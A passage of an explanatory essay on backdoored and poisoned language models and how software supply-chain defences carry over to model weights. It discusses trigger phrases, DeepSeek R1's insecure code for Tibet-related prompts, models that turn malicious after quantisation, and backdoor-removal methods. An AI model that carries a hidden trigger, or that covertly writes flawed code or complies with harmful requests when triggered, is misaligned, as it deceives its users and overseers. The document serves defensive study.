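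The second kind of evidence is much stronger because accidents rarely produce anything so specific and so useful to an attacker. A saboteur who wants deniability is therefore limited to the kind of harm that accidents cause. In CrowdStrike's tests, the judge found no vulnerability in nearly three-quarters of the programs for the Tibetan control system, and an attacker would still have to find and break into the rest.

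### Backdoors that look like bugs

Programmers can also pass off sabotage as a mistake. The Underhanded C Contest, started by the computer scientist Scott Craver in 2005, invited people to write readable programs that secretly did something wrong, preferably through a flaw that would look like an honest error if anyone found it. In 2015 the task was to write software for nuclear inspectors that would accept a fake warhead as real. The winning program mixed up two formats for storing numbers, a mistake a programmer could make by accident.

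A judge who had only the winning program could not have told whether its author was dishonest or careless. Investigators of real software usually have more evidence. The 2003 change to Linux could have passed for a typing error, but it appeared in a copy of the code that was supposed to be generated automatically from the main repository, and the main repository had no matching entry. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers disclosed in 2014, exposed passwords on a large share of the world's websites. Within days of the disclosure, reporters used the commit history to identify the programmer responsible, who called it an oversight, and the colleague who had reviewed the change and missed the flaw.

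The random-number generator Dual EC DRBG is closer to the problem with weights, because its suspicious constants alone were not proof of a backdoor. The evidence came from outside the algorithm. In 2013 newspapers reported on leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's role, and the US standards agency then withdrew its support for the generator. Two years later, the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers compared old versions of the firewall software and found that somebody had replaced one of the generator's constants in 2012. The new constant looked as random as the old one, but Juniper had not approved the change.

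Such records can show that somebody acted deliberately without revealing who it was, as with Jia Tan's commits to XZ.

### Which training records could help

A developer could keep comparable records of how it made a model.

| Training record | Nearest record in software | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Where each training example came from, and who added it and when | Commit | Whether somebody inserted examples of the behaviour |
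| Instructions to the people who write or rate example answers | Specification | What the developer asked for |
| Checkpoints saved during training | Earlier releases | When the behaviour first appeared |
| Training code, settings and random numbers | Build log | Whether the run matched the one the developer approved |

Suppose the museum discovers that "blue umbrella" makes its chatbot switch to French. The supplier can try the phrase on every saved checkpoint. If the switch is missing after pretraining but present after fine-tuning, the supplier can search the fine-tuning data. Three hundred French answers to messages about blue umbrellas, all uploaded from one account in an afternoon, would be hard to explain as an accident. To check whether those examples caused the switch, the supplier could fine-tune the earlier checkpoint again without them.

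Finding no such examples would make an accident more likely but wouldn't prove one, because a model can learn a trigger from examples that never contain it. The method also depends on knowing the trigger. And if the poison came from the public web, the records may lead to a page that anyone could have edited.

The data from R1's later training would be the most informative record in DeepSeek's case. Insecure programs paired with mentions of Tibet would point to sabotage. If the data contained only political answers, CrowdStrike's explanation would be much more plausible. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not this data, so outsiders cannot check. Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, as CrowdStrike mentions, so Chinese officials may be able to learn more than R1's users can.

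The developer also controls its own training records, so it could alter them if it had sabotaged the model. Provenance tools are meant to prevent this by having the developer commit to its records beforehand in a form that others can verify. Training records are most useful when the developer is the victim and wants to find the culprit.

A customer doesn't always need proof of intent to reject a supplier. It can do so because it distrusts the supplier or because the code is bad, though a prosecutor would need to show more. SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, along with other companies' products developed using them.

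### Hidden triggers with an honest purpose

Even proof that somebody planted a trigger doesn't establish an attack, because some model owners plant triggers for protection. In *Retire the “Positive Backdoor” Label*, Li and Kim (2026) tested three such methods on small Llama models. Instructional Fingerprinting marks ownership by training a model to give an identifying answer to a secret phrase. SudoLM withholds certain knowledge, such as medical information, from anyone who doesn't enter a key. With SafeTrigger, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model adds a secret phrase to each prompt, which makes the model behave safely even if a customer has trained it on harmful examples.

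Li and Kim want people to stop calling these methods "positive backdoors" and propose the neutral term "Secret Alignment". All three methods use the same mechanism as an attack, and Li and Kim argue against assuming they are secure without strict testing.

The ownership marks appeared every time the owner used the secret phrase, even after further fine-tuning and the removal of the least important 20% of weights. But they also appeared without that phrase. When the model wrote text with no prompt, the mark appeared in 0.7% of 2,000 outputs, compared with the 0.05% its inventors had reported. Random phrases in a format like the owner's triggered it about half the time, and phrases similar in meaning to the secret one triggered it in all 16 tests.

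A customer who came across one of these marks would see a model give a strange fixed answer to an unexplained phrase, and many planted backdoors look the same. The customer might ask the owner, but the owner may not want to reveal the phrase. Li and Kim point out that a mark is no longer secret once the owner has used it to prove a claim.

A mark does not reliably identify a model's owner. Li and Kim warn that somebody else could add a second mark and claim to have made the model. Investigators would have a similar problem if they tried to identify an attacker by finding out who knew a trigger, because a person can learn a trigger from someone else or add one to a model that another person made.

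The other two methods were easier to defeat. A customer who trained a competing trigger into a model protected by SafeTrigger raised the success rate of harmful requests from 5.5% to 18.76%. People could often get past SudoLM without the key by writing the beginning of the answer for the model.

### What the customer asked for

In Bulut's experiment, a language model reviewed a supplier's updates and flagged 40 of the 47 that redirected web requests. Bulut also gave it summaries of the same 47 updates with the customer's instructions changed to allow the redirect, and it flagged only one.

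In one example, the reviewer described the change identically under both briefs, but put the chance of an unauthorised security problem at 93% under the first and 5% under the second. A good reviewer should let the brief affect its rating this way, because a company may well ask its supplier to move requests to a new address. The same update still violated a brief that allowed a redirect to a different address from the one the update used.

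Software reviewers make this judgement too. A line of code that sends customer records to an outside server could be theft or a backup, and the reviewer needs the specification to tell which. Bulut could write a correct brief for every update because the customer had commissioned the work. Someone who downloads a model from a public site usually hasn't commissioned it and can compare it only with the publisher's description.

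Without an agreed brief, a Chinese regulator might regard R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong as compliance with the law, while a programmer elsewhere might regard them as hidden behaviour triggered by a name. Semgrep makes the same point about models that refuse requests for hacking tools or romance: "one user's model poisoning is another's alignment problem." The insecure code is different, because no published Chinese rule requires it, and a regulator in Beijing would have as much reason as a customer in Tibet to call it a defect.

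## Which defences from software security carry over

Governments mostly advise companies to protect AI models with the tools they already use for software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) gives the broadest advice, which it released with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated in March 2026. It recommends digital signatures, safe file formats, bills of materials, reproducible builds and monitoring, and says that general rules for managing suppliers still apply.

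In the United States, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* will adapt a catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for language-model assistants, AI agents and AI developers. NIST was still developing the overlays in October 2026, when it renamed the project because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Another NIST publication, written for developers, already identifies the parts of a model most important to security and describes good practice for securing them.

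The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes two exceptions in *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025). It finds that existing practice does not deal well with poisoned training data or backdoors in neural networks, and that both need new protections. Whether that is right depends on the defence, because existing defences guarantee quite different things.

### Signing and hashes

Publishers usually sign a file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single weight does.

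Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for doing this with models. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The publisher's software calculates a hash $H$ for each file $f_i$ in the release, puts the hashes in a list $m$, and signs the list with a private key:

$$m = \big(H(f_1), H(f_2), \dots, H(f_n)\big), \qquad s = \text{Sign}(m, \text{private key}).$$

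A user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The list can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The signature goes in a separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the files.

A valid signature proves as much about weights as about a program. If an attacker swaps a checkpoint on a model hub or republishes an altered one under someone else's name, the signature check fails, as long as the user knows whose signature to expect.

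A signature also has to cover the right files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* points out that publishers often sign only some of a release's files, such as the weights. Anyone who can edit the release can then change the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release would prevent this, but it is rare on open hubs, where people expect to edit templates and configuration files.

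Publishers have begun to adopt the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. In OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac describes work with Kaggle, another model hub, whose upload software creates a signature that the site then checks. Maruseac would like frameworks such as PyTorch to refuse to load a model whose signature fails, so that users who never check signatures themselves still get some protection. Download tools such as Ollama would need to check signatures too.

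Checking models is further behind than signing them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used platform for running models in the cloud. KServe does not verify models it fetches from ordinary online storage, so a company could serve a substituted model without any warning. Kliukovkin has proposed two checks. One compares the download with a hash the company recorded in advance, which catches any later change. The other requires a signature from an approved publisher, which still works if an attacker controls the storage site and everything on it.

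Both checks can be fast. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing it afterwards added up to 53%. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and that a graphics processor could be up to 269 times faster. Speed matters because an insider can alter a model after the first check, so companies would ideally repeat the check before every use.

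Signing a model does not help if the model was already bad when it was signed. Suppose a museum's supplier unknowingly trains a chatbot on poisoned examples and then signs the result. The signed list contains the hashes of the poisoned weights, so every later check succeeds because the museum has received exactly what the supplier made. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the same warning about data, where a checksum "only verifies integrity against the source".

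Maruseac argues that signing is especially important for models because nobody can tell from the weights whether one is malicious. This uncertainty gives users a reason to prefer a publisher they trust, but an honest publisher can't tell either and may sincerely vouch for a model with a backdoor. SolarWinds customers had a similar problem with a signed program, but engineers could later take it apart and find the malicious code.

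### Rebuilding a quantised model

A reproducible build can show that a finished product came from its stated source, which signing doesn't. The Debian project has spent a decade making reproducible builds possible for its version of Linux. In continuous tests, over 96% of packages in one recent release are identical, byte for byte, when testers build them twice in deliberately different conditions.

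In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked how often outsiders could do this with quantised models. Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy, often from someone other than the original developer. The developer's signature covers only the original weights, so it can't be used to verify the copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but they could sign a tampered copy just as easily.

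In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained usable weight files. They defined the independent verifiability rate as

$$\text{IVR} = \frac{\text{files that outsiders can rebuild exactly}}{\text{files examined}},$$

and required the publisher to have recorded everything needed for the rebuild. The rate was 0 out of 198.

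The original weights and any calibration data were publicly available for 148 repositories, at least under a generous definition of availability. Every repository lacked a full record of the software environment. Nineteen model descriptions named the version of the quantising program, but none stated which compiler built it, for which type of processor, or with which arithmetic settings. The GGUF format has no standard field for any of this.

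Arithmetic settings matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to calculate $1.23 \times 4.56 - 5.60$. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets

$$5.61 - 5.60 = 0.01.$$

If it does both steps as one operation and rounds at the end, it gets 0.0088. Real processors keep many more digits, but quantising involves choosing a scale for each small block of weights, and a tiny difference can change which scale is chosen, and so change the stored numbers. Liu and Tsai quantised one model into four formats on two types of processor, and only one format came out identical on both. A single compiler setting made all four match with no measurable loss of quality, but it was still not the default in September 2026.

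The comparison with Debian is somewhat unfair. Debian's figure measures whether packages come out the same when rebuilt, whereas Liu and Tsai's main figure measures whether publishers have recorded enough for someone to attempt a rebuild. A verifier can sometimes rebuild a file without that record by guessing the environment, as was possible for at least three of the 198 files.

Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher who disclosed more than most. They reproduced one using only the model descriptions. When they added the missing arithmetic setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each table of weights, they reproduced seven of the eight on one type of processor and five on another. The file that failed on both came from an older version of the program, which adapted itself more closely to the machine that built it. In a separate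 test, they couldn't reproduce the publisher's calibration data, the statistics that guide some quantisation, even from the same text. Using their own version changed 141 of the model's 335 tables, so publishers have to release the statistics themselves.

Quantised models are unverifiable mainly because of poor record-keeping, which publishers could easily fix. Until they do, attackers can hide changes among innocent differences. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small random changes could be mistaken for the effect of an unknown build environment. Liu and Tsai also made a few targeted changes that led the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and all their statistical tests missed them.

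Rebuilding only a sample of the model is a tempting shortcut. If an attacker has altered $m$ of a model's $N$ blocks and a verifier rebuilds $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

A 95% chance of detecting a change requires rebuilding about 26% of a large model if ten blocks were altered, and 95% of it if only one was. A full rebuild is simpler and catches any change.

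But even a perfect rebuild only shows that somebody quantised the original honestly. If the original weights contain a backdoor, the rebuilt copy will still match the published one byte for byte, and both may well contain the backdoor. Researchers have also made models that behave normally until they are honestly quantised, and then turn malicious. Rebuilding reproduces the malicious versions too, and Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect them.

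### Verifying a full training run

To detect a backdoor added to the original weights, a verifier would have to repeat the training, and much less is known about how to do that. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) lists random steps, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific adjustments as reasons why training is hard to reproduce. Rounding is a worse problem in training than in quantisation because each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so a small early difference can affect everything after it. Repeating the training also costs about as much as the original run, whereas a laptop can rebuild most Debian packages.

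A developer could train a model on one of the processors that can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. A customer would have to trust the chipmaker but would not have to retrain the model to check it. Kliukovkin mentions a research system, Atlas, that combines such hardware with public logs to cover a model's whole life. Spoczynski and Melara have a design for checking large models on graphics processors, but its signed statements depend on features they describe as future ones. They also say that current methods can't efficiently tie a finished model to a verified record of its training data.

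If all of this worked, a customer could rule out an intruder who changed the weights during or after training, which would be valuable. The customer still couldn't rule out poisoned data, because the poisoned documents would be on the list of inputs and honest training on them would produce the backdoor. For ordinary software, a reproducible build is useful because it shows that the program came from source code people can read. A verified training run shows that the model came from hundreds of billions of tokens, and reading every one might not reveal what a model will learn from them.

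The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends reproducible builds for models too. It suggests that developers release a model's components with build instructions, so users can build the model themselves and check it against a hash. This advice is reasonable for quantised copies and perhaps for small models, but few customers could follow it for a large language model.

### File formats, scanners and bills of materials

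Safe file formats protect only against malicious code in a model's files, and they work as well for models as for any other kind of data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says such formats rarely have significant disadvantages. They don't protect against poisoned data or altered weights, because a backdoor consists of numbers, like the rest of the weights, and can be stored in a safe file. The chat template also remains a script, whatever format the weights are in.

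Malware scanners cover the same kind of tampering less completely. They found the trojans and malicious templates in November's Malspark scan, but they can miss code that attackers split up and hide among the weights, and they don't recognise learned backdoors. Tools that look for learned backdoors use different methods and have the limits of an audit. These tools include AI agents that Microsoft found can spot anomalous edits to weights.

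Ordinary scanners can still catch some consequences of a backdoor. Minnich and colleagues warn that a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run malicious code. That code still has to reach a computer and run there, so the computer's security software has its usual chance of stopping it.

Bills of materials help with all three kinds of tampering, but only after someone has discovered the problem. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. The list treats AI systems as software, so its entries add to the ordinary ones. The guidance is voluntary, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency expects to revise it as the technology changes (ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial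 intelligence*, 2026). CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency issued with many partners that July, covers software in general.

If researchers discover that a popular dataset contains poisoned data, a company that has recorded which datasets it used to train each model can find the affected models in minutes. OpenSSF's GUAC tool searches such records, and Maruseac describes using it to find every model trained on a dataset that a company wants to withdraw.

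Good records could also make up for a weakness of fingerprints, which stop matching a bad model as soon as somebody fine-tunes or quantises it. The next version of the signing standard should let a publisher state that one model is a quantised copy of another, so users could trace the descendants of a bad checkpoint even though every file is different. Its developers have not yet settled the format. One proposal put each statement on its own line, but somebody could delete a line. People who republish a model to deceive others will also leave out its ancestry.

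### Repairing a model

Engineers who find the umbrella branch in a program can delete it. The owner of a tampered model can go back to an earlier version, retrain, or try to remove the behaviour from the weights.

If a fault arrived with a new version of a model, restoring an earlier version works much as it does for software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises companies to keep a registry of model versions that they have verified, tested and approved, which gives them a version to restore. If the model was poisoned during pretraining, there may be no clean version, and retraining is expensive. Removing the hidden behaviour from the existing model is therefore attractive, and recent results are better than one might expect from the sleeper agent experiments.

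*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove an unknown backdoor by first adding a known one. Suppose the museum suspects that some phrase makes its chatbot switch to French, but doesn't know that the phrase is "blue umbrella". It trains the chatbot to switch for "green teapot" as well, then trains it to stay in English when it sees "green teapot". If both phrases work through the same part of the model, the second round of training should also weaken the effect of "blue umbrella", without the museum having to identify that phrase.

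To test whether backdoors share parts in this way, the researchers measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activity $h_l$ of each layer $l$, averaged over many prompts $x$:

$$\Delta_l(t) = \text{average of } \big[h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\big].$$

They compared the changes for different triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0. Some pairs of different types, such as a fixed string and a writing style, still scored 0.6 to 0.8. All these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so the changes may be similar partly because the answers were.

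The table gives the share of 99 harmful requests that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed to refuse when the trigger was present.

| Defence | Fixed string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Deleting the smaller half of an adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Storing weights at lower precision | 83% | 88% | 69% |
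| CROW, an earlier removal method | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR, another earlier method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR's 8% came with a drop in the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left this score about the same or slightly higher. It also worked on a Qwen and a Mistral model, though the Mistral model became somewhat less helpful when the researchers repaired it after training.

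The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. When Iwahana and colleagues used a dummy that made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor for harmful requests. A company could guess that an attacker might want to bypass safety training, and make a dummy for that, but it is much less likely to guess that an attacker wants one brand of aircraft recommended over another. It could add and remove dummies for several goals, but this would take more computing power and might damage the model. Iwahana and colleagues also did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and designed a backdoor to work differently inside the model.

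Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, take a suspect model and merge it with a clean one, which they train on less than a tenth of the original examples. In its simplest form, merging means averaging the two sets of weights:

$$w_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\, w_{\text{suspect}} + (1 - \lambda)\, w_{\text{clean}},$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The hope is that both models have learned the useful task, so averaging preserves it, while only one has learned the backdoor. Lethe also adds harmless explanations of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. Across five language models and eight kinds of attack, it reduced the backdoors' success rate by up to 98% and did better than eight earlier defences. Chen and colleagues report that it held up against attackers who had adapted to it.

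The 98% is a best case, and the set-up favours the defender. Chen and colleagues imagine a customer who gives a base model and training data to an outside company and gets back a fine-tuned model that may have a backdoor. The customer still has the base model and some clean data. If the base model already had a backdoor from pretraining, a supposedly clean partner made from it would presumably have the backdoor too, and averaging would not dilute it.

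Removal methods are worth using, particularly on fine-tuned models from outside suppliers. But an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't check that a repair has worked, or that it will survive later training. The methods that provably remove a backdoor without finding it don't yet work for language models.

### Limiting what a model can do

A language model produces text. If it deletes a file or sends an email, some other program has read the text and carried out the instruction, and engineers can write that program to refuse. Let $A$ be the set of actions the surrounding software will carry out, and let $d(a)$ be the damage that action $a$ can do. Then for any model $M$ and any single action it takes,

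$$\text{damage from } M \le \max_{a \in A} d(a).$$

Least privilege carries over because the limit it sets doesn't depend on the model's weights, just as it doesn't depend on a suspicious program's code. The limit is the same whether the model is honest, poisoned or secretly loyal to somebody, and whether its trigger is a phrase, a topic or something no auditor would think of.

Bulut's reviewer completely missed the backdoors that changed one character of a web address. A company could have blocked them all without inspecting the model by letting the finished code contact only a short list of approved addresses, as long as the altered addresses weren't on the list.

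The eight-nation guidance calls for the software in AI systems to be deployed with least privilege, meaning only the permissions it needs, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. Many companies are instead giving agents broad permissions so that they can do more work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a review of 142 studies, sorts coding assistants into six levels by how much they can do without approval. At the lowest level, a person accepts or rejects each suggested line. At the fourth, the assistant runs commands on the developer's machine. At the fifth, it works alone and a person reviews only the finished result, by which time a flaw may have reached systems that other people use.

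They find that risk grows with this authority, and that most proposed defences rely on a model to judge whether something is safe. Such defences don't enforce least privilege, and if the judging model has a backdoor, its approval is little evidence of safety when the trigger is present. A rule in ordinary code that blocks payments above £100 doesn't have this weakness, and reviewers can read it. Jha and colleagues list enforceable limits on agents' authority among the problems that still need research, partly because it is hard to predict what a general-purpose agent will legitimately need.

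Least privilege fails when the harmful output is of the kind the model is supposed to produce. A museum chatbot with no access to anything can still give a wealthy donor a discouraging answer. Permissions can't separate good advice from bad, and a person who follows the advice uses their own privileges. Least privilege also can't stop a payroll program from calculating slightly wrong salaries, but people can check those against a known formula, which seldom exists for advice.

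All the traditional defences apply to code that a model writes, because that code is ordinary software. A reviewer can read it, scanning tools can search it for common flaws, and testers can try to break in. For example, DeepSeek's R1 wrote a website that did not check who was logged in. R1 took no forbidden action in writing it, and the danger began when somebody put the site online, but a reviewer could see that the administrator's page was open to everyone without understanding R1's weights.

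People who use AI to write software often skip this step. Jha and colleagues cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 applications written largely by AI. They also cite evidence that programmers with AI assistants wrote less secure code while feeling more confident about it. A few deliberate flaws would be hard to notice among so many others, and people with little programming experience might not recognise them.

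The best available check on a model's advice is to compare it with advice from other models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests running several models trained on different data and investigating when one model's results differ noticeably. This could expose a chatbot that favours one company, provided the other models don't share the bias. Running several models costs more, as the guidance acknowledges, and language models disagree for many reasons other than tampering. The guidance also recommends monitoring inputs and outputs, but this is most useful for catching behaviour that looks unusual, and a well-designed backdoor of this kind would produce answers that look ordinary.

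### The defences compared

The table sorts the defences by whether their guarantees for code also hold for weights. Auditing is the nearest substitute for code review.

| Defence | Guarantee for code | Guarantee for weights | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and hashes | The files come from a known publisher and have not changed | The same, including for a model poisoned before signing | Yes |
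| Safe file formats | Opening a data file does not run hidden instructions | The same | Yes |
| Least privilege | A program can take only permitted actions | The same for actions, with no protection from bad advice or from flawed code that people use elsewhere | Yes |
| Malware scanning | Finds many known kinds of malicious code | Finds them in a model's files but does not recognise learned backdoors | In part |
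| Bills of materials | Users can find out whether they have a bad component | The same if the records include datasets and parent models | In part |
| Returning to an earlier version | Removes a fault that came with an update | The same if a clean checkpoint exists, which it may not after poisoned pretraining | In part |
| Reproducible builds | The program matches source that people can read | A quantised copy matches its original, if the publisher recorded the settings; full training runs remain impractical to repeat | In part |
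| Patching | Engineers can delete the fault and confirm that it is gone | Removal methods often suppress a backdoor, but an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm it | No |
| Code review | A reader can find out what a suspicious part does | No audit method does this reliably without the trigger | No |
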